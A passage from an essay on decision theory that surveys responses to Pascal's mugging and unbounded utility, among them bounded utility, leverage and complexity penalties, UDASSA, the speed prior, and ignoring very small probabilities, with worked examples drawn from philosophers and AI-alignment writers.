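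Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which says that if she would prefer A to B after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer, she should prefer A to B now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Lin would prefer her own ticket if she learned what the stranger's pays, and his if she learned what hers pays, so the principle implies that she should prefer each ticket to the other. Savage accepted the same principle for questions with finitely many answers. Among the best arguments for his version are that people who violate it choose strategies that are sure to turn out worse than an available alternative, and that they will pay to avoid information, and Lin does both. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary, since nobody who is about to look out of a window has a finite list of everything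 that might be outside.

Some philosophers hold that rationality constrains each choice separately, and not how choices at different times fit together. If so, Lin is not irrational, but we also lose this support for the finite principle, and with it much of the case for expected utility. A narrower reply is to exempt from the principle only those gambles that are worth more than any of their possible results. But the only reason for the exemption is to avoid the paradox, and Lin still loses her $50.

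Christiano's proof also assumes that an agent cares only about the probabilities of outcomes and not about how a lottery produces them. Seidenfeld and colleagues find that an agent with unbounded utility may have to give up this assumption. They work with Bruno de Finetti's theory, in which an agent sets prices for gambles and is coherent if no finite collection of its bets is sure to lose. Let Z be the payoff of a St Petersburg game, and toss one more coin. The gamble X pays 2Z on heads and 2 on tails, while the gamble Y pays 2 on heads and 2Z on tails. X, Y and Z each give a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. But X and Y together always pay 2Z + 2, so the fair prices of X − Z and Y − Z must add up to 2. At least one of the two prices is therefore positive, and the agent strictly prefers X or Y to Z, so its preferences depend on more than probability and utility.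 Accepting such preferences would not help Lin, whose two tickets conflict with the Countable Sure Thing Principle whether or not she thinks them equally good. Seidenfeld and colleagues do not conclude that utility must be bounded, and hope for a theory between Savage's and de Finetti's.

### Slightly less than a bound

The Countable Sure Thing Principle does not quite imply that utility is bounded. In another of Russell and Isaacs' examples, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. No real-valued utility function can represent this, because the aquarium would have to be worth more than any multiple of the park. Yet her preferences satisfy the principle. The principle does rule out an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. Russell and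 Isaacs call the absence of such a sequence Limitedness.

They prove that the allowed preferences are exactly those that an ordered list of bounded utilities can represent. The agent compares the expected values of the first utility on the list, and looks at the next only to break a tie. The list can be infinite, but it must start with a most important utility.

Maggie has no defence against a Pascal's mugger who promises her the aquarium, because she will give up her trip to the park for any probability above zero that he delivers. The principle that protects her from Lin's losses doesn't stop her from chasing tiny chances. To get from Limitedness to a bound on a single scale of utility, we also need von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity axiom, which Russell and Isaacs think is attractive mainly because it makes the mathematics easier.

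Russell and Isaacs also have doubts about their own conclusion and say they are not sure what to think. Vann McGee objected that if utility is bounded, there must be some date so distant that we should trade a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. This assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same utility however the future goes. Another example is a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences perfectly sensible, but those preferences lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

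### A joint constraint on prior and utility

An agent with unbounded utility runs into trouble only when it faces a lottery like L, and it need not face one if it considers extreme outcomes improbable enough. Suppose hypothesis n has probability 2^(−n). If its utility is 4^n, the expected utility diverges, as in the previous section. If its utility is n, utility is still unbounded, but the expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2. On this view, the paradoxes arise because the utility function is not integrable with respect to the agent's own probabilities, meaning that the expected absolute value of the utility is infinite.

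Finite mixing and ordinary learning also preserve integrability. A mixture of finitely many lotteries with finite expected utilities has a finite expected utility too. If the average absolute utility is 2 and the agent learns something to which it gave probability 1/100, the new average is at most 200. Only an infinite mixture of lotteries with finite expected utilities can lack one, so a defender of unbounded utility can deny that the agent must rank every such mixture.

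Several sets of axioms support this position. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives conditions on preferences that hold exactly when some utility function represents them and has a finite expected value for every lottery considered. The lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes, and the utility function can be unbounded. *Utility need not be bounded* changes Savage's axioms to admit St Petersburg games only as "second-class citizens", much as mathematicians treat functions with infinite integrals. It excludes from the start versions of the game that alternate between gains and losses. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* instead removes Savage's bound by dropping the requirement that the agent rank every pair of decisions.

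If the constraint is integrability, designers can't choose a prior and a utility function separately. With a universal prior, de Blanc's theorem rules out the unbounded utility functions it covers, so the constraint comes close to requiring bounded utility. Other priors give designers more freedom, but they need a reason to believe that outcomes with very large utilities are as improbable as their utility function requires.

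Christiano doubts that any reasonable prior keeps the expected value of an unbounded utility function finite. He thinks that a reasonable person's beliefs about how many happy people the universe might contain already give a divergent expectation, as in the St Petersburg game. An open-minded agent can't rely on current physics to avoid this problem. If a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, there are only finitely many possible outcomes and one of them must be the best, but the agent also gives some probability to different physics. Restricting the agent to a finite list of outcomes at any one time would keep its expected utilities finite, but its decisions could then depend on where the list stops.

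Yudkowsky objects to deriving a bound from such difficulties. McGee had argued that an agent with unbounded utility will accept an infinite series of bets that ruins it. Yudkowsky replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". In his view, decision theory should help an agent pursue its values, not replace them with more convenient ones. This is a good reply to a bound whose only purpose is to make sums converge, but it is less effective against Christiano's proof, which does not use a utility function. The proof shows that certain preferences conflict, so someone who loves life without limit has to give up dominance or accept other limits on what he can rank. Designers can choose a utility function, but if they want it to reflect what people value, they face the same conflict.

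### Recklessness, timidity and transitivity

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the choice is hard even if every lottery has only two outcomes. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, a thousand with probability 0.999^3, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so you keep accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket offers 10^50,000 years, but the probability that you get them is less than one in 10^21.

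Any theory of how to rank such prospects must have at least one of three features:

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite payoff such that the small chance of it is better than having the first for certain.
- Timidity: for some payoff, a slight reduction in the chance of getting it outweighs any increase in its size, however strictly we define "slight".
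- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, a big enough increase in the payoff can make each small reduction in probability worthwhile. A chain of such exchanges leads from certainty down to any probability above zero, and by transitivity the last prospect in the chain is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless about payoffs when their utility has no upper bound, and timid when it has one. Transitivity is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give it up.

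Recklessness again leads to the problem of a lottery that is better than any of its outcomes, even without assuming expected utility. It also makes infinite payoffs overwhelmingly important. A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff to any modest payoff that is certain, so it must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation whose members are almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything they have on looking for one instead of building a utopia.

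A simple utility function shows what timidity involves. Suppose an agent's utility for saving N lives is

U(N) = N / (N + 10^10).

Suppose an agent's utility from saving N lives is N/(N + 10^10), which increases with N but never reaches 1. For small N it is close to N/10^10, so saving a thousand lives is worth almost exactly a thousand times as much as saving one. Saving 10^13 lives for certain has a utility of 1/1.001, or about 0.999. A 99.8% chance of saving more lives, with none saved otherwise, is worth less than 0.998, however many lives are at stake. The agent therefore prefers saving 10^13 lives for certain to a 99.8% chance of saving 10^80.

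More strangely, the agent's choice can depend on whether other people are saving lives elsewhere. Francis, in *Summary*, explains a case of this from Beckstead and Thomas, which can be calculated exactly with this utility function. Suppose that people in a distant galaxy have a 99.8% chance of saving 10^13 lives, whatever the agent does. The agent can either save 10^80 lives here if their rescue succeeds, or save 10^13 lives here in 0.1% of cases, all of them cases where their rescue fails. The first option has expected utility just under 0.998. The second raises the probability that someone saves 10^13 lives to 0.999, so its expected utility is 0.999 × 0.999, or slightly over 0.998. The agent therefore chooses a 0.1% chance of saving 10^13 lives over a 99.8% chance of saving 10^80. If the distant people were not attempting a rescue, it would choose the 99.8% chance of saving 10^80.

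An agent with bounded utility can also favor acting on unlikely hypotheses. Suppose it is 99.9% confident in historical records that 10^13 lives have already been saved. Saving one more life is worth about 10^(−16) if the records are true, and 10^(−10) if they are false and nobody has been saved. Saving one life on condition that the records are false therefore has an expected utility of 0.001 × 10^(−10) = 10^(−13), about ten times that of saving a hundred lives on condition that they are true. The agent acts on a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false because each life saved would add far more utility if that hypothesis were true.

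Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound on utility even harder to accept than an upper one, since extra years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. But without a lower bound, the agent is exposed to threats as large as the one in Yudkowsky's original story.

### Who sets the bound, and can a bounded agent be mugged?

Even if rationality requires utility to be bounded, none of these arguments determines the scale of the bound, so the designers have to assume one. The 1 in U(N) is only a choice of unit, but the agent's decisions depend on 10^10, the number of lives at which utility reaches half its maximum. If the designers replace it with 10^20, the utility of saving 10^13 lives falls to about 10^(−7), and the agent will give up those lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^30. With 10^10, the agent refuses even a 0.2% risk of losing them, although both versions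 are bounded and satisfy the axioms.

The designers may be unsure whether value has a limit, and giving some weight to each possibility does not avoid recklessness. Suppose they give 99% weight to U(N) and 1% to a utility that rises by the same amount with every life. The weighted sum still has no upper limit, so the agent is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same is true of anyone who applies expected utility theory to uncertainty about values, gives any weight to a reckless theory, and respects unanimous verdicts among the theories they take seriously. They add that this may be a reason to handle uncertainty about values differently, for example by following only the theory one thinks most likely.

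A bound limits what the mugger can gain by naming a larger number. For the agent with scale 10^10, if nobody has yet been saved and a life is worth $10 million, five dollars are worth half a millionth of a life, or 5 × 10^(−17) units of utility. The mugger's promise can add at most 1 unit, so the agent pays if it assigns a probability above 5 × 10^(−17) to his delivering an enormous number of lives. It would refuse the stranger whose story had a probability of 10^(−100), but it would still pay the mugger if it shared the 10^(−16) estimate of Bostrom's Pascal. With a scale of 10^100, the agent would pay the stranger too.

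The threshold also falls as more lives are saved. If N lives have already been saved and the scale is S, the agent will pay a sum worth a small number c of lives whenever the probability that the mugger's story is true exceeds about c/(N + S). After 10^13 rescues, the agent with scale 10^10 will therefore pay five dollars at a probability a thousand times lower than before, because the value of saving a few more lives has fallen faster than the value of what the mugger promises.

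## Leverage penalties: making great influence improbable

Designers who don't want to change an agent's values by bounding its utility can instead change its prior, so that a hypothesis becomes less probable the more lives the agent could affect if it were true. If the probability of affecting N lives is about 1/N, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* proposes a prior of this kind to limit how much an agent can lose to the mugger.

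Such a prior is ad hoc unless there is an independent reason to think that great influence is improbable. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one, and Yudkowsky developed it in *Pascal's Muggle* under the name "leverage penalty".

### One person in N

Suppose a world contains N people, one of whom can decide what happens to all the others. Someone who knows only that he lives in this world should assign a probability of 1/N to being that person.

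Yudkowsky's version allows people to share responsibility. Suppose that at most ten people can be responsible for any one event, and that at most ten events can determine a person's fate. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 people, so the average person helps determine at most 100 fates. At most 100 people in every N can therefore help determine N fates each, and a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them. With numbers as large as the mugger's, the factor of 100 makes no practical difference.

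The penalty still lets people believe that they matter a great deal. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could one day support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10^(−68), which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. People on Earth get that much by looking around the room. If only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries contain experiences like theirs, those experiences are about 10^69 times more probable for an early human than for a randomly chosen being. (If our descendants run many simulations of their ancestors, the evidence is weaker, but the leverage penalty does not force anyone to believe in such simulations.)

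No evidence could convince an agent with a leverage penalty that it can affect a googolplex lives. The agent would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. By Yudkowsky's most generous estimate, a century of human sensory experience could supply a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26), or about 3 × 10^26 bits. Whatever the agent observed, it would always be more probable that its neurons had rearranged by chance and produced a false impression of the evidence.

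### The physicist's dilemma

Yudkowsky imagines that the agent tells the mugger his offer is too improbable, and the mugger then tears open the sky and appears in the gap at a keyboard. The agent concedes that the mugger has extraordinary powers but remains certain that he will not save a googolplex people, and it keeps its five dollars. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

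The same agent works at a physics institute, where a colleague has found some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent calculates that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. Everyone alive today has some influence over whether those people exist, because humanity could destroy itself first. Even if each person's share of that influence is only one part in ten trillion, dividing a googolplex by ten trillion reduces its exponent of 10^100 by only 13. The agent therefore applies a leverage penalty so large that it rejects the equations despite the data.

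The colleague asks whether the equations could be true while her own actions balance out so exactly that they make no difference to the future. The leverage penalty allows this, because it applies to her influence and not to the equations. But the agent would then have to be practically certain that nothing anyone does affects humanity's survival, which is no easier to believe. The penalty makes great influence improbable in both cases, which gives a good result with the mugger but a bad one with dark energy, which nobody had in mind when devising a reply to the mugger.

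Yudkowsky later noticed that the agent might behave sensibly even so. Suppose it gave the sky less than a one in a billion chance of splitting open, whereas the mugger's story makes this likely. Seeing the sky split raises the probability of the story from 1/N to at least 10^9/N. With N lives at stake, the expected gain is at least a billion lives, whether N is a googolplex or 3↑↑↑3. The agent hands over the five dollars, and the strength of the evidence determines how much it would pay. Similarly, the physicist could work hard to protect the googolplex future people because the data favour the equations, while being almost certain that those people will never exist.

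Yudkowsky finds this reasoning a bit suspicious, because the agent's actions respond to the evidence but its beliefs hardly do. He thinks he would also pay if he saw the sky open, but he would do so because he had concluded that his prior was wrong.

### Adding a complexity penalty

Before there is any evidence, a leverage penalty alone does not justify refusing the mugger. An agent that assigns probability 1/N to his saving N lives expects to save one life for five dollars, which is a good price. Yudkowsky's agent counteroffers a penny for N/500 lives. The smaller number is 500 times more probable, so the agent expects to save one life for a penny, and it pays.

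The sums do not converge either. Suppose that hypothesis n puts n lives at stake, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a probability proportional to 1/n. Every hypothesis then contributes the same amount to the expected number of lives, and there are infinitely many of them. If the agent considers only the first M and scales their probabilities to add up to 1, the expected number of lives is

M / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

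This comes to about 134 for the first thousand hypotheses and about 69,500 for the first million, so the answer again depends on where the agent stops. The agent cannot include every hypothesis, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and no scaling can make the probabilities add up to 1. Probabilities proportional to 1/n² do have a finite total, but the expected number of lives is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and is therefore infinite.

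Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. Write K(n) for the Kolmogorov complexity of n, and give hypothesis n the weight

2^(−K(n)) / n.

Multiplying by the n lives at stake cancels the division by n, so the hypothesis contributes 2^(−K(n)) to the expected number of lives. These contributions add up to at most 1, because they are the chances of mutually exclusive events. If the reference machine is fed coin tosses, as in the definition of the universal prior, and no program is the beginning of another, then 2^(−K(n)) is the chance that the tosses spell out the shortest program for n. The tosses cannot spell out the shortest programs for two different numbers at once.

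The combined penalty makes the agent much harder to persuade. If a mugger's story is 332 bits long, the expected gain from paying him, before any evidence, is about 10^(−100) lives, whatever number of lives he names. Evidence that favours his story by a billion to one raises this to 10^(−91), so the agent still refuses after seeing the sky open. At $10 million a life, it will pay five dollars only after about 311 bits of evidence. That is a lot for a stranger to provide, but a person could in principle receive it, unlike the 3 × 10^100 bits needed to believe him.

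A penalty based on counting people does not cover every kind of payoff. If the mugger threatens to make one victim suffer with an intensity of N, the threat can be true without anyone being one person in N. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed another case, in which the mugger runs a googolplex simulations of human history one after another. For five dollars, he will keep a dust speck out of one person's eye in each simulation still to come. He makes the same offer to a few people in every simulation, so perhaps one person in a billion has this enormous influence. The limit of 100 people per fate no longer holds, because any number of earlier people can slightly affect a later one.

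A different difficulty is that if the penalty applies only to the person with the influence, bystanders who overhear the mugger can believe him even though they have the same evidence as the agent. If one of them stepped forward to pay, he would then find the story incredible too. Another commenter suggested penalising the location instead. The mugger is also one person among N, and he is unlikely to make his offer on this particular street. The agent and the bystanders should then assign his claim the same probability.

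### Who is the randomly chosen person?

Hanson's argument treats the agent as a random draw from the people in its world, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. The rival self-indication assumption also makes a world more probable in proportion to its population, because more people means more chances of being one of them. A world of N people becomes N times more probable, which cancels the 1/N chance of being its one influential inhabitant and so removes the leverage penalty.

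Alex Mennen, who has criticised the penalty on LessWrong, argues in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* that an agent that values every life equally should bet as the self-indication assumption recommends. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it can bet on which. If each person stakes $2 to win $1 on there being two, they lose $2 in total if there is one person and win $2 in total if there are two. The bet breaks even on average, so people who care about the total should accept any better odds. Someone who thought the two-person world twice as likely as the one-person world would also consider these odds fair.

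Mennen also describes a case that involves no lucky position. There are N copies of the agent, and the mugger approaches one of them. If it refuses to pay, he kills the others. Mennen thinks the agent should use updateless decision theory, which means choosing the policy that is best according to its prior, before considering which copy it is. Since all the copies follow the same policy, paying saves nearly N lives if the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis is penalized only for its complexity.

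Critics pointed out that the agent should also consider a far more probable world with N copies and no genuine mugger, where ordinary swindlers approach one copy in ten billion. If every copy follows a policy of paying, N/10^10 of them lose five dollars each, which outweighs the remote chance of saving N lives. Mennen replied with a world of N² copies in which genuine muggers approach N of them, each with power over N others. The critics can then propose a world with N² copies and only swindlers, Mennen can respond with one that has N³ copies and genuine muggers, and so on. Mennen compares the result to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum. The argument for the leverage penalty gives no reason to think that the expected number of people is finite, and if it is infinite, the self-indication assumption yields no probabilities.

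Paul Christiano's doubts about the penalty also concern whole worlds. If one person's decision can affect N people, he argues, there can also be N people in ordinary situations who make similar decisions and, for example, eat N sandwiches between them. Every decision then has similarly enormous stakes. The leverage penalty makes it improbable that the agent occupies a special position, but it does not make large universes improbable. In Christiano's proof that certain preferences conflict, the outcomes could be entire universes, each more than twice as good as the last. No one inside them needs to have any influence, so a leverage penalty does not remove the contradiction for an agent with those preferences.

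### Weighting observers by description length

UDASSA, an older theory first proposed by the computer engineer Wei Dai, leads to something close to the combined penalty without mentioning influence. The name stands for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". In *Summary of UDASSA*, Hal Finney describes it as a theory about observer-moments, periods of conscious experience too short to contain any noticeable change. In UDASSA, an agent should think of its present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by the universal prior.

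Finney expects the programs that contribute most to an observer's weight to have two parts. One generates a universe and the other picks out the observer within it. Picking out one of N observers takes log₂ N bits if no observer is easier to specify than any other. If the universe takes K bits, each observer has a weight of about

2^(−K − log₂ N) = 2^(−K) / N.

In the combined penalty, the leverage penalty becomes part of the complexity penalty, because the description includes the bits needed to find an observer.

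In *UDASSA*, King and Ravid argue for this rule over other ways of sampling observers because the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any alternative is bounded by a limit that depends only on the alternative's complexity. A similar argument supports the universal prior, but neither argument shows that the world really assigns weights to observers.

The weights also protect against the mugger less well than they appear to, because some observers are much easier to specify than others. The first person in a queue of a googolplex people has a short description, just as a googolplex has a far shorter description than most numbers of its size. If that person also has power over everyone else, a few dozen extra bits may be enough to pick him out. His weight is then much greater than 2^(−K)/N, and an agent that values every life equally is again vulnerable to the mugger.

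The agent can avoid this by also using the weights in its utility function, so that it cares about each person in proportion to that person's weight. Mennen considers a version of this idea. Suppose the agent thinks its own weight is 10^(−100) of the total, and a mugger claims power over people whose combined weight is 3↑↑↑3 times as large as the agent's. All the weights add up to at most 1, so his claim can be true only if the agent's weight is far smaller than it thought. The most he can offer is the whole total, which is 10^100 times the agent's original estimate of its own weight. The agent refuses if it assigns his claim a probability below 10^(−100).

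This works because the weights have a finite total, which bounds the agent's utility. Mennen doubts that such weights exist in reality, and in an infinite universe that looks the same everywhere, no finite description would distinguish one place from another. If the weights are only a matter of preference, he sees no reason to care less about people who are hard to specify. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai himself gave up the theory in favour of updateless decision theory.

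Without relying on UDASSA, Yudkowsky asked what kind of reality would match the combined penalty. His answer draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. Each universe would receive an amount of reality that halves with each additional bit in its description, and would divide this amount among everything in it. Several commenters objected that nobody can test whether such a multiverse exists. Yudkowsky replied that he was not claiming it does. He wanted to show that the two penalties are consistent, which requires only one possible reality in which both are correct.

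### Does anyone believe the penalty?

Mennen's most direct objection is that people who refuse the mugger do not think he has a 1/N chance of telling the truth. Suppose that after opening the sky, the mugger adds that if his story is true, so is some unlikely proposition X. Most people would take this as evidence for X and bet on it at good enough odds. An agent that still gives his story a probability of 10^9/N has no reason to change its estimate of X.

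Yudkowsky admits that he would abandon his prior if he saw the sky open. The mugger in his dialogue argues that someone who would believe a story after seeing certain evidence must already give it some probability. Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent, but says that this is excusable in someone with limited computing power. For example, a person may give a theorem a probability of 0.5, then see a lemma that implies it, and give the theorem and the lemma together a probability of 0.9. He thinks seeing the sky open would be like seeing the lemma, because it would reveal a mistake in his earlier reasoning.

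Mennen answers that thinking of the lemma is enough to change one's mind about the theorem, and that thinking about the sky should be enough to change the agent's mind about the mugger. If the agent would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the truth after seeing the sky open, and the chance of seeing this is 10^(−12), then the mugger's chance of telling the truth must be at least 10^(−15) today. Limited computing power doesn't justify a lower probability once the agent has done the multiplication. The rule that probabilities add up to 1 doesn't require any as small as 1/(3↑↑↑3) either, because a person can consider far fewer than 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses. Mennen concludes that people refuse to pay because their utility is bounded.

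The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the penalty "a crude hack", introduced because everyone had agreed not to change the utility function. He thinks the mugger's claim is far more probable than the penalty implies, but he would still refuse to pay, because rewarding people for naming large numbers encourages more people to name them, just as robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint. If the mugger opens the sky, Mowshowitz would pay, because someone who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars than by lying. He keeps a milder form of the penalty because he thinks evidence of great influence is often misleading and an agent should discount it.

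A reader replied that the harm from encouraging swindlers is tiny compared with even a very small chance of saving a googolplex lives. Without a leverage penalty, the incentives Mowshowitz worries about should hardly affect an agent that values all those lives equally. Mowshowitz answered that similar agents in other worlds, including the mugger's, face the same choice, so a good policy has enormous benefits too. Both sides of the comparison then involve very large numbers, and the agent again has to compare sums that may be undefined.

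Someone could defend the penalty without Hanson's argument by comparing it to Occam's razor. No observation proves that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, but nobody can learn anything without favouring them. Perhaps an agent must likewise assume that great influence is improbable in order to make decisions. However, a bound on utility would also allow it to make decisions, without changing its beliefs about dark energy.

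Yudkowsky said he knew of no better prior than the combination of the two penalties. Hanson said the leverage penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected new scenarios to upset the solution before long. Yudkowsky first called the problem "semi-open", but changed this to "wide-open" after a reader objected that even a correct answer would need much stronger arguments before anyone could safely build it into an AI.

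### Penalising running time

Designers could instead penalise the time a hypothesis takes to compute, as Yudkowsky considered doing in *Pascal’s Mugging*. The best-known prior of this kind is Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior. In a simplified form, a program p that takes t steps to produce its output has the weight

2^(−|p|) / t.

If simulating a life takes at least one step, a program needs at least N steps to simulate N lives. Its weight is at most 2^(−|p|)/N, so it contributes at most 2^(−|p|) to the expected number of lives. The sum converges, as it does under the combined penalty, with no assumption about who the agent might have been. But this works only if large utilities take a long time to compute. It fails if the agent's utility is a score on a screen, because a program can display "googolplex" in a few steps.

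The two penalties lead to different beliefs about physics. A leverage penalty lets the agent believe that a googolplex people exist in a region of space it can never affect. A running-time penalty makes those people as improbable as the mugger's, because a program has to simulate them whether or not anyone can help them. The running-time penalty would therefore lower the probability of the colleague's theory of dark energy even if humanity's survival were already certain, provided that it counts the steps needed to simulate the universe's future inhabitants.

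An agent using the speed prior could take the galaxies for Yudkowsky's painted backdrop. Simulating 10^80 atoms takes at least 10^80 steps, so a hypothesis that does this is penalized by at least 266 bits compared with one that takes a single step. The agent will prefer a program that computes only the light reaching our telescopes if the extra code for deciding what to leave out is shorter than the resulting reduction in the penalty. Better telescopes will not change this preference, because the two programs predict the same observations. The computation needed to simulate a galaxy could be evidence against the galaxy's existence only if the agent had reason to think that a machine of limited speed was computing its world.

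In quantum physics, the agent could learn from experiment. With the best known general methods, the number of steps an ordinary computer needs to simulate entangled particles doubles with each extra particle. A running-time penalty therefore penalizes the hypothesis that 300 such particles behave exactly as quantum theory predicts by about 300 bits, and the agent will expect large quantum computers to fail. It could change its mind if one of them solved a problem that no fast ordinary program can solve, because no fast program would then fit its observations. A leverage penalty gives the agent no reason to doubt the machine in the first place, unless the machine would let the agent affect an enormous number of lives.

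## Ignoring very small probabilities

Designers can change an agent's decision rule so that it treats any probability below some threshold as zero when it chooses. This doesn't require changing what the agent believes, as a leverage penalty does, or what it values, as a bound on utility does. The agent can still believe that the mugger might be telling the truth, or that a googolplex people might one day exist, and refuse to give him five dollars.

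Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg game. With a threshold of one in a million, a player ignores each outcome in which the first heads comes on the twentieth toss or later. The remaining nineteen outcomes each add a dollar to the expected value, so a ticket is worth about $19.

### Choosing the threshold

Kosonen (2022) lists some proposed thresholds in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he considers the chance of 50 tails in a row from a fair coin negligible. He thinks agents ought to ignore such probabilities,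 though each may set its own threshold within reason.

Nicholas Smith defends the weaker claim that a rational agent may, but need not, ignore very small probabilities. He argues that decision-making is a practical task and that no practical task requires infinite precision. His rule also gives a value to gambles that otherwise have none. In the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game that alternates between gains and losses, the outcomes contribute 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … to the expected value, and the total depends on the order in which the agent adds them. If the agent ignores all but finitely many outcomes, the order no longer matters.

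The appeal to precision has a weakness, because the precision a task needs usually depends on the stakes. A millimetre gap matters less in a fence than in a jet engine. But to stop the mugger, the rule has to ignore a small probability however high the stakes. Any particular threshold is also hard to defend. Under Monton's threshold, Bostrom's Pascal keeps his wallet at a probability of 10^(−16) but not at 10^(−15). Beckstead and Thomas point out that a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it.

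Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tries to derive the threshold from the agent's lifetime. One reason to care about expected values is that the average return from many similar gambles tends to approach them. That reason fails if the agent can expect never to win such a gamble. Suppose someone offers 10^100 happy lives and the agent gives the offer a probability of 10^(−21). If the agent accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, it would accept about 1.9 billion, and its chance of never winning would be 0.999999999998. Sotala's first rule is to ignore a gamble if its probability, multiplied by the number of such gambles the agent can take in its life, is less than 1.

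Sotala admits that 1 is probably too high, because people who used it would not wear seat belts, and he has no way to determine a better number. A commenter showed how to profit from the rule with an "Inverse Lottery". Ten thousand people each take a ticket. One of them, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000, and the others receive $1 each. People who follow the rule and expect to take only a few such tickets ignore the risk and accept, and the organiser makes $10,001 a round. Sotala is also unsure whether to count the gambles of one individual or of a whole species. The larger the group or the longer the lifetime, the lower the probability threshold, and an agent that expected to run forever could not ignore any probability above zero.

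### Dropping outcomes, states or tails

With an agreed threshold, designers must still specify what the agent compares with it. In the simplest version, the agent deletes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and maximises expected utility.

Pruss (2022) describes a game in which a player receives K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and a very large N. If there are 10^12 equally likely outcomes, an agent that ignores probabilities below 10^(−10) ignores every outcome, leaving no probabilities to scale up. Yet the player can lose at most a dollar and wins about $500 billion on average. If the agent instead groups the prizes into blocks of a thousand, each block has a probability of 10^(−9) and the agent ignores none of them. Its evaluation of the game therefore depends on how its designers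 divide up the outcomes.

Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if they have the same utility, but this does not help in Pruss's game, where all the prizes differ. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping payoffs of similar size, for example those within a factor of ten of each other. This works for Pruss's game, but not for a lottery with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times the last, when the threshold is one in a million. The essay concedes that it has no solution for that case.

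Dropping outcomes can also lead the agent to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. In one of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 3%. Option A pays $10 for numbers 1 to 50, $100 for 51 and nothing for the rest. Option B is the same except that it pays $100 for number 50. In both options the chance of $100 is below 3%, so the agent drops that outcome. The expected payoff is then 50/99 × $10, or about $5.05, for A and 49/98 × $10, or $5, for B. The agent chooses A, although B pays $90 more for number 50 and the same for every other number.

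A second version drops improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. When the agent compares two options, it treats numbers as belonging to the same state if each option pays the same on all of them. Kosonen shows that this can make preferences run in a circle. Suppose the threshold is 2% and there are three options:

| Number picked | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
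| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When the agent compares A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, so it keeps that state and prefers A, which is worth $20. When it compares B and C, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%, so it drops that state and prefers B. When it compares C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so it drops both and prefers C. If the agent instead divides the states by all three options at once, its preferences are no longer circular and it chooses B. But it chooses A over B when C is unavailable, so the availability of C affects its choice between A and B even though it doesn't choose C. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that an agent that excludes improbable states is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

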